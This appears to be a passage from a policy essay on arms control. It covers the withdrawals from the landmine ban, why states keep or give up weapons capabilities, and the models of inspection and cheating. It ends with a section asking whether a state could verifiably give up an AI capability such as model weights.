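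The total number of warheads has been falling mainly because Russia and the United States have been dismantling old ones, but the number available for use has already started to rise. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that military stockpiles grew by about 130 in a year, to 9,745. Some older decisions to give up weapons are also being reversed. Britain, which withdrew nuclear bombs from its air force in the 1990s, said in 2025 that it would buy 12 aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs.

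Most of the material from dismantled warheads also still exists. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia promised to dispose of part of their weapons plutonium so that nobody could use it again. The American government ended its disposal programme in May 2025 and offered the plutonium to industry, and Russia formally left the joint agreement that October, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). France's president ordered an increase in the country's arsenal in March 2026. France has said it will make any new warheads it needs from material it recovered when it reduced its arsenal in the 1990s.

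## Do weapons bans survive when the threat of war grows?

Finland destroyed about a million anti-personnel landmines between 2012 and 2015, after joining the treaty that bans them. It left the treaty in January 2026 and now plans to buy a million new ones. Landmines are a good test of a ban because many governments destroyed their stockpiles, and some want the weapons back now that war looks more likely.

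### What the treaty requires

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes close, and it can still do so decades after the war ends. Six charities and campaign groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, mainly because mines were harming civilians. The Mine Ban Treaty opened for signature in Ottawa in December 1997 and came into force in 1999.

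Members of the Mine Ban Treaty must immediately stop using, making, storing and transferring antipersonnel mines, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). They have four years to destroy existing stocks and ten to clear mined land. They can ask for more time to clear land but not to destroy stocks. Mines that only a vehicle can set off remain legal.

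Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. Greece missed its 2008 deadline and Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and neither has finished. When Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine still had more than three million mines that it should have destroyed.

The treaty has no inspection body. Members report on themselves each year. Campaigners compare these reports with other public information in the yearly *Landmine Monitor*, but they say it is not "a formal inspection regime". The total of 55 million therefore depends mainly on what governments have declared. Few people doubt it, probably because most of these governments had no strong reason to cheat.

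The governments with the most use for landmines have mostly not joined the Mine Ban Treaty. In late 2025 the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2025), listed 31 states outside the treaty, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas. Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, only Britain and France have joined.

### Mines kept for training

Article 3 of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention lets members keep some mines to develop ways of finding, clearing and destroying them, and to train people to do it. It sets no figure but limits members to the "minimum number absolutely necessary", according to the *Article 3* page on the treaty's website. Members have since agreed to review their numbers every year, destroy any surplus, and look for alternatives to live mines. Each government still decides how many are necessary, much as the laboratories that hold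 smallpox virus help decide which research needs it.

At first, governments thought they needed many mines for training and research. Landmine Monitor's *Mines Retained for Training and Research (Article 3)* (2021) reports that treaty members had destroyed 1,034,543 of the mines they originally set aside, or 88%. This implies that they first set aside nearly 1.2 million and still had about 140,000. Seven members had never reported using any of their training mines. They included Djibouti and Togo, which had declared theirs in 2003.

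Sixty-two members were keeping mines by 2025, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Bangladesh and Finland had the most, with more than 12,000 each, and another 21 countries had more than 1,000 each. Angola got rid of its last 511 in 2024.

Finland set aside 16,500 mines for training under the Mine Ban Treaty and expected them to last about 20 years. In March 2022, a decade after joining the treaty, it still had 15,789. At that rate the supply would have lasted more than 200 years, so Finland had kept far more than it needed. But the mines were only about 1.5% of its old stock, far too few to defend a long border, so the exemption wasted some effort and did little damage to the ban.

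### Five withdrawals

A member can leave the treaty by notifying the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and explaining its reasons in full. The withdrawal normally takes effect six months later. No member had used this procedure until 2025, when five did within two months.

| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
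| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five border Russia and gave the threat from Russia as their reason. They had joined several years after the treaty came into force, and Finland and Poland, which had large stocks to give up, waited longest. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the convention banning cluster munitions, weapons that scatter small bomblets over a wide area, in March 2025. It gave the same reason.

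The five have different plans for new mines. Estonia said in March 2025 that it had no plans to stockpile or use them, while Lithuania said that summer that it wanted to start producing them. Poland and Finland plan to make millions, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026).

### Why Finland changed its mind

Finland has published the most about its reasons. In 2004 the government decided to join the treaty in 2012 and to start buying substitutes in the meantime. These cost €300 million and included drones, better anti-tank mines, night-vision equipment, and explosive charges that a soldier sets off while watching the target. Part of the money went on rocket launchers that can also fire cluster munitions, which Finland has never agreed to ban.

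The Finnish Defence Forces described this programme to parliament in June 2022, less than four months after Russia's full invasion of Ukraine, and said they did not regard anti-personnel mines as critical or indispensable. Their statement, Puolustusvoimat's *Jalkaväkimiinakiellosta irtautuminen ja jalkaväkimiinojen käytön, varastoinnin, tuotannon ja siirron salliminen* (2022), explains that Russian troops mainly clear mines with explosives or with rollers and ploughs mounted on tanks. Small pressure mines have almost no effect against these methods, though they greatly slow soldiers clearing a field by hand. The Defence Forces also thought that drones and sensors might eventually create the same fear and uncertainty as mines.

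Three years later the parliament's Defence Committee supported leaving the treaty and said that no other system could replace that fear. Its opinion, Puolustusvaliokunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto PuVL 4/2025 vp* (2025), relied heavily on evidence from the war in Ukraine. Russian minefields had helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, and mines had slowed infantry attacks by commanders who accepted very heavy losses. Mines are also cheap and keep working when an enemy jams radio signals, while more advanced weapons may fail. The committee noted that the Defence Forces had never recommended giving mines up.

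The two documents conflict less than they seem to, since a weapon can be useful without being indispensable. But the committee heard mostly from officials, officers and defence companies, and listed no humanitarian organization among its witnesses. Its evidence was that minefields worked when troops combined them with artillery, drones and counterattacks, which makes it hard to tell how much the banned mines add to the legal ones.

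The committee also declared that treaties must not bind Finland in a way that weakens its security. A government that takes this view will keep a weapons ban only while the weapon seems unimportant.

### Ukraine's suspension

On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to take Ukraine out of the Mine Ban Treaty. A member that is fighting a war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends, so Ukraine could not legally withdraw during the war. In July it instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, arguing that the war entitled it to do so. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high, driven by conflicts in Myanmar* (2025) and other news reports incorrectly called Ukraine's move a withdrawal.

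The legal argument for suspending the treaty is weak. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use these mines. A ban on a weapon of war would mean little if it lapsed whenever a war began. Landmine Monitor calls Ukraine's suspension unlawful.

By then Ukraine was already breaking the treaty. In UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), the campaigners' researchers said they had been reporting new mine use by Ukrainian forces since 2022. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with more mines. Russia, which never joined the treaty, has used mines much more widely and has dropped some from drones. Ukraine had earlier given up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and understandably would not accept a further disadvantage against the country that invaded it.

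The wartime rule prevented Ukraine from leaving legally but did not stop it from using mines. The rule also gives any member that expects an invasion a good reason to leave while it still can. This may have made the five withdrawals more likely, or at least made them happen sooner.

### Who stayed

Most members of the mine ban treaty have not left, which counts against the view that the ban lasted only while mines seemed unnecessary. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently, and 162 countries are now bound by the treaty, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The five that left did so openly and legally, with six months' warning to their neighbours, whereas the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons while secretly expanding its programme.

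Most of the members that stayed do not expect a land invasion, so counting them can make the ban look more secure than it is. Eight members shared a land border with Russia in early 2025. One of them, Belarus, is Russia's ally. Of the other seven, five have left, Ukraine has suspended the treaty, and only Norway has kept to it.

Norway has stayed in the treaty despite its fear of Russia. It helped to create the treaty, and in August 2026 it promised 580 million kroner to protect civilians from mines and other leftover explosives, according to Counter-IED Report. But its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, while Finland's is 1,340 kilometres long. Lebanon is another partial exception, since it joined soon after a war with Israel. But it has suffered badly from mines laid by others, and its army had little prospect of stopping Israel with mines of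 its own.

So the ban has mostly failed among the members that felt most threatened, and it has held elsewhere. It still matters that the five left openly, because a state that had cheated in secret could not have made promises like Finland's about how it will use mines. *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, from the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, says the country will keep its other obligations under the laws of war, including an older agreement that restricts how armies may use mines and requires them to mark or clear minefields. Finland says it will lay no live mines in peacetime and will map any it lays in a war. These promises would be harder to keep in a long war than the government suggests.

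### How long rebuilding takes

In an October interview in Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026), Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the Finnish army's inspector of engineers, said the Defence Forces hoped domestic landmine production would begin in 2028. They had budgeted about €100 million for the first million mines, or roughly €100 each, but had signed no contracts. Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing* (2026) had reported in January that the first models were due in 2027. Both dates may be right, since prototypes come before mass production, or the project may already have been delayed.

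On this schedule, production will start about two years after Finland left the treaty and nearly three years after its parliament approved the withdrawal. That is slow for such a simple weapon, and filling the warehouses will take longer. The Defence Committee said in 2025 that Finnish industry already had the necessary skills, and that companies had expanded their production of explosives since 2022. Fuses are the hardest part to make, but testing and official approval take the most time.

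The ban has also slowed Finland down. Finland cannot easily import mines because most of the countries it trades with are still bound by the ban and are not allowed to make or sell them. Some Finnish companies may also hesitate to make mines, because customers in those countries might object to buying their other products. The committee therefore wanted the Defence Forces to lead the work and offer long contracts.

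Destroying the old stock had a real military effect. Mikkonen said that mines can last more than 50 years in storage, so many of the old ones might still have been usable. Finland destroyed the last mines it did not need for training in August 2015, and it will have gone at least 12 years without a stock for fighting a war, including the years after 2022 when it most feared an attack.

The benefit to civilians is less clear in Finland, where the mines were locked in military stores and hurting nobody. Destruction probably did more good in countries with weaker governments, where soldiers might have laid the mines in a civil war or looters might have stolen them. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 3,500 in 2013. They have since risen to at least 6,929 in 2025, the highest total since 2020 according to Human Rights Watch's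 *Landmines* (2026).

Just over half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the treaty. This is weak evidence that the ban protects people where governments accept it, because governments fighting civil wars are less likely to join. The figures also include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty does not cover.

The next country to leave the treaty may be able to rearm faster than Finland, because once Finnish factories are making mines, it could buy them there while it builds its own factory. Mikkonen thought that Poland and the Baltic states might be interested in Finnish mines, and about half a dozen Finnish companies could make them. The defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, wants to maintain domestic production "under all circumstances", according to Ukrinform's *Finland plans to produce anti-personnel mines*.

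## Why do states keep some capabilities and give up others?

Usefulness explains many decisions to keep or give up a capability. Finland, for example, gave up landmines when an invasion seemed unlikely and wanted them back once one seemed possible. But usefulness does not explain why the United States and Russia keep the smallpox virus, which neither says it would use, or why Soviet leaders expanded a biological weapons programme that most of their senior officers rated well below nuclear weapons.

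The table below compares the main cases. "Military value" is how much leaders and officers seem to have valued the capability when they decided whether to keep it. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Case | Military value | Civilian value | Substitutes | Ease of hiding | Inspection | Destroyed or removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox virus | Insurance against rivals | Research, now shrinking | Related viruses | Very easy | WHO safety visits | Nearly all other known samples | Two collections |
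| Rinderpest virus | Low | Vaccine | Genome sequences | Very easy | FAO and WOAH approve laboratories | Most samples | Stocks in a few laboratories |
| US biological weapons | Doubtful | None | Nuclear weapons | Easy | None | Weapons and agents | Defensive research |
| CIA shellfish toxin | Small | Slight | Other poisons | Very easy | None | Nothing in 1970 | About 11 grams |
| Soviet biological weapons | Disputed | Real vaccine work | Nuclear weapons | Easy | None | Stockpiles, apparently from 1989 | Closed military laboratories |
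| US and Russian chemical weapons | Low by the 1990s | Slight | Conventional and nuclear weapons | Hard in bulk | OPCW, constant | All declared weapons | Know-how |
| Syrian chemical weapons | High | Slight | Chlorine | Fairly easy | OPCW, obstructed | 1,300 tonnes of chemicals | Undeclared munitions and equipment |
| Iraqi chemical and biological weapons | High | Slight | Few | Fairly easy | UN, obstructed | Nearly all | Know-how, lost shells |
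| South African nuclear weapons | Low after 1989 | Uranium for isotopes | Safer borders | Bombs easy, plant hard | IAEA, afterwards | Six bombs | Weapons-grade uranium |
| Soviet warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan | Uncertain without launch codes | Uranium for fuel | Aid and assurances | Hard | Little | All warheads | Ukraine's missile factories |
| Libyan nuclear and chemical programmes | Low, far from a bomb | Slight | Trade and diplomacy | Fairly easy | IAEA and OPCW | Nuclear equipment | Undeclared mustard shells |
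| Swedish and Taiwanese nuclear programmes | Disputed | Nuclear power | American help | Moderate | IAEA | Weapons projects | Know-how, power reactors |
| US and Russian nuclear arsenals | Very high | Slight | None | Missiles hard, warheads easy | None now | Most Cold War warheads | Thousands of warheads each |
| Finnish landmines | Low in 2012, high by 2025 | None | Drones, anti-tank mines | Easy | Self-reporting | About a million | Over 12,000 for training |

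No government in the table willingly gave up a working weapon that it considered vital and could not replace. The evidence for this is partly circular, because historians tend to infer a weapon's value from what its owner did with it. Maas warns in Verfassungsblog that people often assume an abandoned technology was never viable. The American biological programme is the case least open to this objection, because officials recorded their doubts about the weapons before Nixon decided to end it.

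Every state also kept something, even if it was only know-how. When a state kept more than know-how, the rules usually allowed it, as with South Africa's uranium, or the item was small enough to hide.

### Reasons for keeping a capability

American officials kept smallpox partly because they feared that other countries had hidden stocks. But a rival's stock gives a state reason to keep its own only if doing so would help counter the rival's. In 1969 nobody could check what biological weapons the Soviet Union had, and Nixon gave up the American ones anyway because he could answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

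Some governments want to keep their options open, like South Africa with its uranium and the hedging states that Levite describes. People also tend to mind losing something more than they would enjoy gaining it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* (Egeland 2022) suggests that this effect makes an existing arsenal harder to give up than a planned one. Finland, however, destroyed mines that it could have stored for decades. The mine ban required it to do so within four years, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed South Africa to keep its uranium indefinitely.

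Exemptions can grow, as the smallpox research programme did, but they can also shrink. Governments destroyed most of the mines they had first set aside for training. Mine clearers had more than they could use, and few had careers that depended on keeping the surplus.

Careers and budgets mattered a great deal in the Soviet Union, where ambitious biologists helped persuade the leadership to expand the biological weapons programme. South Africa had a similar lobby for nuclear weapons. According to Egeland, the armed forces, the intelligence services, the Atomic Energy Corporation and the state arms company all resisted disarmament behind closed doors, and they lost. De Klerk had an unusual advantage because the bombs were secret. Earlier governments had not spent decades telling voters that the country's survival depended on them, so he did not have to argue against that belief in public.

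Secrecy helped a toxin survive at the CIA, where three men kept it after the president had ordered it destroyed, without any senior official knowing. But leaders' ignorance can explain only why small stocks are kept, because a programme with tens of thousands of staff needs money that someone at the top has to approve. The Soviet biological weapons programme was that large, and Gorbachev knew about it while he was denying it existed.

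Egeland gives a lot of weight to status. Of the four states that inherited Soviet warheads, only Russia kept them, although it was less threatened than its neighbours. It had inherited the Soviet Union's permanent seat on the Security Council and its legal position as a nuclear power. Status is only part of the explanation, since Russia also had the launch codes and the warhead factories. Status can favour disarmament too. A senior Ukrainian official said that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty would give his country "a kind of passport to the international community of civilized nations".

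The cost of disposal explains why states delay giving up a capability better than it explains why they keep one. The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons, though decades late and far over budget. The two laboratories that still hold the smallpox virus could destroy it in a few days at almost no cost.

Poor inventories explain the forgotten smallpox vials in Bethesda and much of the rinderpest virus that laboratories still held after eradication. They are a much less convincing explanation for Syria's undeclared chemical weapons, because the government had tried to mislead inspectors for ten years.

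### Reasons for giving one up

American and Soviet officers had similar doubts about biological weapons, but their governments made opposite decisions within about two years of each other. States are therefore more likely to give up a weapon if it has little use, but someone without a stake in the weapon has to be in a position to point that out.

A substitute does most to help a state give up a capability when the state plans it as part of that decision. Finland planned replacements for its mines when it decided to join the mine ban. Substitutes for live smallpox virus became available one at a time, as regulators accepted tests on related viruses. By then, the World Health Assembly had dropped the deadline that might have forced laboratories to switch.

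Outside pressure works better the more the target needs the country applying it. Taiwan relied on the United States for arms and reactor fuel, and it gave in to American pressure twice. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that American sanctions limited the spread of nuclear weapons from the mid-1970s, and his argument persuaded reviewers for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security. But President Obama had little to threaten South Africa with when he asked it to give up its uranium, and President Zuma refused.

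Promises of protection are hard to separate from pressure, because an ally can threaten to withdraw them. According to Egeland, West Germany gave up the idea of its own bomb after large protests at home and American threats to abandon the alliance. Sweden is a less certain case. Some of its leaders expected American help in a war, but Egeland stresses that many people at the time doubted the United States would confront a nuclear power to defend western Europe. South Africa disarmed without any promise of protection.

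A change of regime can remove the people who wanted the weapon. Syria's new government invited inspectors in, and South Africa dismantled its bombs as apartheid was ending. In Russia, the change of president achieved little because Yeltsin kept the military officials who had run the Soviet biological programme.

Political upheaval may also help rivals reach agreements. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* argues that upheaval makes each side less sure of what the other wants. Enemies who had ruled out a deal may then risk one with strict inspection, while friendly states that had relied on informal understandings may want a written agreement. She begins with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed while each side doubted the other's intentions. An analysis in War on the Rocks also found that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones.

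Egeland's boldest conclusion is that no state gives up nuclear weapons unless people have come to see them as shameful. One of his closest comparisons is Britain's abolition of the slave trade in 1807, when campaigners defeated a profitable industry during a war with France. The comparison is useful for understanding how vested interests can be overcome, but it is weaker on security, because a rival could not have used its own slave trade to attack Britain.

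He also notes that Nixon renounced biological weapons amid criticism of American herbicides in Vietnam. But Nixon kept the herbicides, which were the most direct target of that criticism. Even if stigma is necessary for states to give up a capability, it does little to explain why they give up some and keep others. Syria hid its bombs when most of the world already condemned chemical weapons, and Finland left the landmine treaty despite the stigma against landmines.

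### How much inspection is enough?

Whatever its reasons for disarming, a state will hesitate if it thinks its rivals will cheat. Simple arithmetic shows how good inspection has to be to prevent cheating.

Suppose a state gets nothing extra by keeping its promise. If it cheats, inspectors catch it with probability d, and it loses P. If they don't catch it, it gains G. Its expected gain from cheating is (1 − d) × G − d × P, so it expects to lose by cheating when d is greater than G/(G + P).

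If G is 1 and P is 4, inspectors need to catch more than 20% of cheats, and if both are 1, more than half. A state that wants the weapon badly has a large G, so inspectors need to watch it more closely.

The penalty, P, depends on what other governments do with the evidence. If they punish only one proven cheat in four, a penalty of 4 averages 1, and the required chance of detection rises from 20% to 50%. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. Syria's case suggests that other governments are also slow to act. Inspectors doubted its declaration from 2014, but the other members of the treaty did not suspend its voting rights until 2021.

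Slow programmes are easier to deter because the chance of detection grows the longer a state cheats. Inspectors with a 7% chance of finding a secret plant each year have about a 52% chance of finding it within ten years. They would probably miss a plant that finished its work in a few months.

Better inspection can also expose a state's other military secrets. Inspectors looking for banned missiles may learn about permitted ones, or find out how well an army guards its bases. Suppose the harm from this exposure is 3 × d, and the rival's restraint is worth 1 to the inspected state. The state will then accept inspection only up to a d of about 33%. When P is 4, a deal is possible with d between 20% and 33%. When P is 1, inspectors need a d above 50%, which the state will not allow, so no deal is possible. Governments that can commit to a harsher penalty therefore need less intrusive inspections.

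### Why arms control is rare

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The world spent $2.7 trillion on armies in 2016, and rivals who would end up evenly matched anyway could save much of that by agreeing to buy less. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that they seldom do so because inspection conflicts with secrecy.

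In their main model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches and can respond with war or weapons of its own. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, a deal holds if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × A − k.

λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other state detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together gain from the deal, A is how much better off a state is with the new weapon than facing punishment, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is what a state that cheats expects to lose when the deal collapses, and the right side is what it expects to win.

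Suppose, for illustration, that S is 1, A is 6 and k is 0.1. If λ is 10%, the other state must detect at least 44% of attempts in each period. If λ is 5%, it must detect only 16%. Weapons that take a long time to build have a lower λ, so they are much easier to limit.

The model also has an upper limit on inspection, though for a slightly different reason than in the simpler arithmetic. The inspecting state may learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal, so the other state foresees this and keeps the inspectors out. Without this danger, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the two sides could agree on inspections strict enough to catch cheating. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman say that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

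The evidence comes from three rivalries, beginning with Iraq after 1991. The office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors had good reason to visit both. But the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

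This convincingly explains why an almost disarmed government behaved as if it had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict, which is doubtful, since some American officials wanted to remove Saddam anyway.

Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because a factory for civilian aircraft could soon make bombers. Britain refused to accept inspectors. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know.

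In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify limits on intermediate-range missiles, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty on these missiles allowed much narrower access. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

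Coe and Vaynman calculate that these three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but fear of inspectors need not explain all of that spending, because governments also buy weapons in the hope of winning.

One suggestion is that a neutral inspectorate could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state had complied. The IAEA and the OPCW come close to this. But both sides must believe the inspectors are neutral, and the CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq gave other governments reason to doubt it.

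### Why inspectors can visit some weapons and not others

Inspectors checked most of the nuclear and chemical cases in the table, but the only biological weapons they checked were those of Iraq, which had just lost a war. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies and offer an explanation based on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use and how widely armed forces and industry use the technology.

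Enrichment plants for reactor fuel and for bombs look much the same, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear work takes place at a few isolated sites, and an inspector there learns little about the rest of a country's armed forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, yet they also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow.

Biotechnology is difficult to limit through arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike and industry uses it almost everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe put four other technologies in this group, including cyber weapons and drones. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, is the only arms control agreement they find covering any of the five in the periods they studied. Chemical weapons are an intermediate case, since few military units handle them but the chemical industry is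 enormous. Chemical companies pressed for inspection rules that would protect their trade secrets.

The theory fits the table well, though Vaynman and Volpe already knew which negotiations had failed when they judged many of these technologies. The two papers explain one of their main examples differently. American and Soviet negotiators failed to freeze missile numbers in 1964 but agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because armies had moved the missiles into underground silos while space rockets still flew from large, well-known launch sites. Both changes probably helped, and the order of events cannot show which mattered more.

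### What the record leaves out

A government that cheated without being caught would appear in the table as having kept its promise. Most of the cheating in these cases was revealed by defectors, officials who talked or the fall of a government. If only half of all secret stocks are ever discovered, there are about as many unknown stocks as known ones, but nobody can check whether half is the right estimate.

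Intelligence agencies have had some success in judging other countries' nuclear programmes. Alex Bollfrass reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates of foreign nuclear programmes during the Cold War were correct well over 90% of the time. Miller (2021) studied close to 200 American assessments of countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966 and found that nearly 80% of those he could test were right. Most countries were not building a bomb, however, so an analyst could often be right by saying so, which makes these figures less reassuring. Bollfrass also found that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

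He found that stricter IAEA inspections tended to go with better intelligence, even though inspectors mostly checked declared sites. Miller similarly argues that a civilian nuclear programme makes a secret weapons programme alongside it more likely to be discovered. But Bollfrass found that agencies made more mistakes about countries that produced nuclear energy. A civilian programme probably attracts attention and gives analysts more to misread. None of this evidence covers biological weapons, which a state can make in much smaller buildings.

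Restraint can go unnoticed too. Maas lists projects that few people remember, including Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and the radioactive "death dust" that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned. Counting such projects would make restraint look more common. Levite (2019) argues in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* that analysts have also made the opposite error, often seeing a weapons programme where a government had little or no real wish for a bomb. Some of the famous reversals may therefore not be reversals, because the country never wanted nuclear weapons.

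Even an accurate list would be too short for firm statistics. The fourteen possible causes discussed in this section can combine in 16,384 ways if each is either present or absent, but the table has only fourteen rows. Several of those rows are also related, since the Soviet collapse affected at least four of them.

Researchers who study nuclear weapons have more cases but still face this problem. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested the causes that earlier statistical studies had proposed and found that few explained much and even fewer improved predictions. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, largely agree, but they point out that a weak statistical result may come from measuring a cause badly. For example, South Korea's president chose an export-led economy in 1964, when the country still traded very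 little, so a study using trade figures would have missed the decision. They have a stake in this argument, because the studies Bell tested had left out Solingen's theory about leaders who favour open economies.

The reasons states keep or give up capabilities may also have changed over time. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, notes that most studies assume the same forces were at work in 1945 and 2010, although nuclear technology has become easier to obtain and the Non-Proliferation Treaty now exists.

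Following one country over time avoids some of these difficulties. Finland had the same border and much the same political system in 2025 as when it joined the mine ban in 2012, so the growing threat from Russia is a good explanation for its decision to leave. But the war in Ukraine also gave the Finnish army new evidence of what mines could do, which may have contributed to the decision.

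## Could a state give up an AI capability, and could anyone check?

A developer trains an AI model by passing enormous amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialized chips. Training produces the model weights, a long list of numbers stored in a file that anyone with suitable chips can copy and run. In an AI capability, this file is the stock, the chips are the equipment, and the researchers have the know-how. Unlike a pile of shells, an AI capability usually also includes a service that people use every day.

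A state could give up some of these parts much more easily than others.

| Part | Destroy | Hide | Copy | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Easy for any one copy | Very easy | Very easy, and exact | Months, with enough chips |
| Chips | Easy | Hard in large numbers | Very hard | Years, if the factories have gone too |
| Research know-how | Impossible | Fairly easy | Easy, through papers, code and staff | Much of it is already published |
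| Services in use | Easy to switch off | Hard if the public uses them | Rivals offer similar ones | Days, if the weights survive |

### Switching off a service

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. It relaxed the order after talks with the company (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The suspension lasted 19 days, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026).

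So a government can stop people using a model almost at once, at least when the company is in its own country. But the order left Anthropic with the weights, which preserved the capability and allowed the service to return so quickly.

The US Defense Department had more trouble giving up a model that its own staff relied on. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. President Trump told the government to stop using them and gave the department six months, though American forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran, according to Fortune (2026). Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who depend on the old one takes much longer. Air Force Times (2026) reported that some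 users delayed the switch and others prepared to switch back once the dispute ended.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the department was about to finish moving its classified work from Anthropic to other AI systems, so it kept the capability despite giving up a supplier.

A company that withholds a capability has not given it up, either. According to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause may well reduce misuse, but an unreleased model still exists, and outsiders know less about it than about one they can use.

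### The deletion problem

A government could delete every copy of a model and still be unable to prove to a rival that it had done so. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of more advanced AI, but this claim does not depend on how dangerous AI is.

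Copies of an AI model's weights accumulate from the start of training. Many groups of chips each hold a copy, and engineers save the unfinished model repeatedly so that a fault does not erase weeks of work. Once the model is in use, the computers that run it hold more copies. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

A hidden copy of a model would also be useful. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of a few chips can then run it. That is too few to serve a whole country, but it might be enough for a small team designing a weapon or doing AI research.

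Inspectors who watched a state erase 500 declared copies of a model would learn almost nothing about whether it had declared every copy. With Syria's shells and South Africa's uranium, inspectors could at least compare what went into the programme with what came out. Copying a file uses up no raw material and leaves the original unchanged, so that kind of comparison would not reveal a hidden copy.

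Searching also helps less. Suppose inspectors start out thinking there is a 50% chance of a hidden stock. If their search would find hidden shells 60% of the time, finding none lowers that chance to about 29%. If it would find a hidden drive only 2% of the time, finding none lowers the chance only to 49.5%. Finding nothing is still evidence, as Rockwood points out, but in the case of the drive it is very weak evidence.

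Smallpox virus is easier to copy than chemical shells but harder to copy than model weights. A scientist can multiply it from one vial, but needs living cells, a laboratory and a willingness to take the risk. Weights are more like the virus's published genome, which nobody can take back. They also last better than most weapons. The old shells that American troops found in Iraq had corroded, whereas a file stays intact if it is kept on a well-maintained drive and copied to a new one every few years.

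Inspectors would do better if they were present before the model existed. But Barnett warns that even tamper-proof records of the whole training process might not be enough, because the developer controls the hardware and could copy the model more easily than any outside thief.

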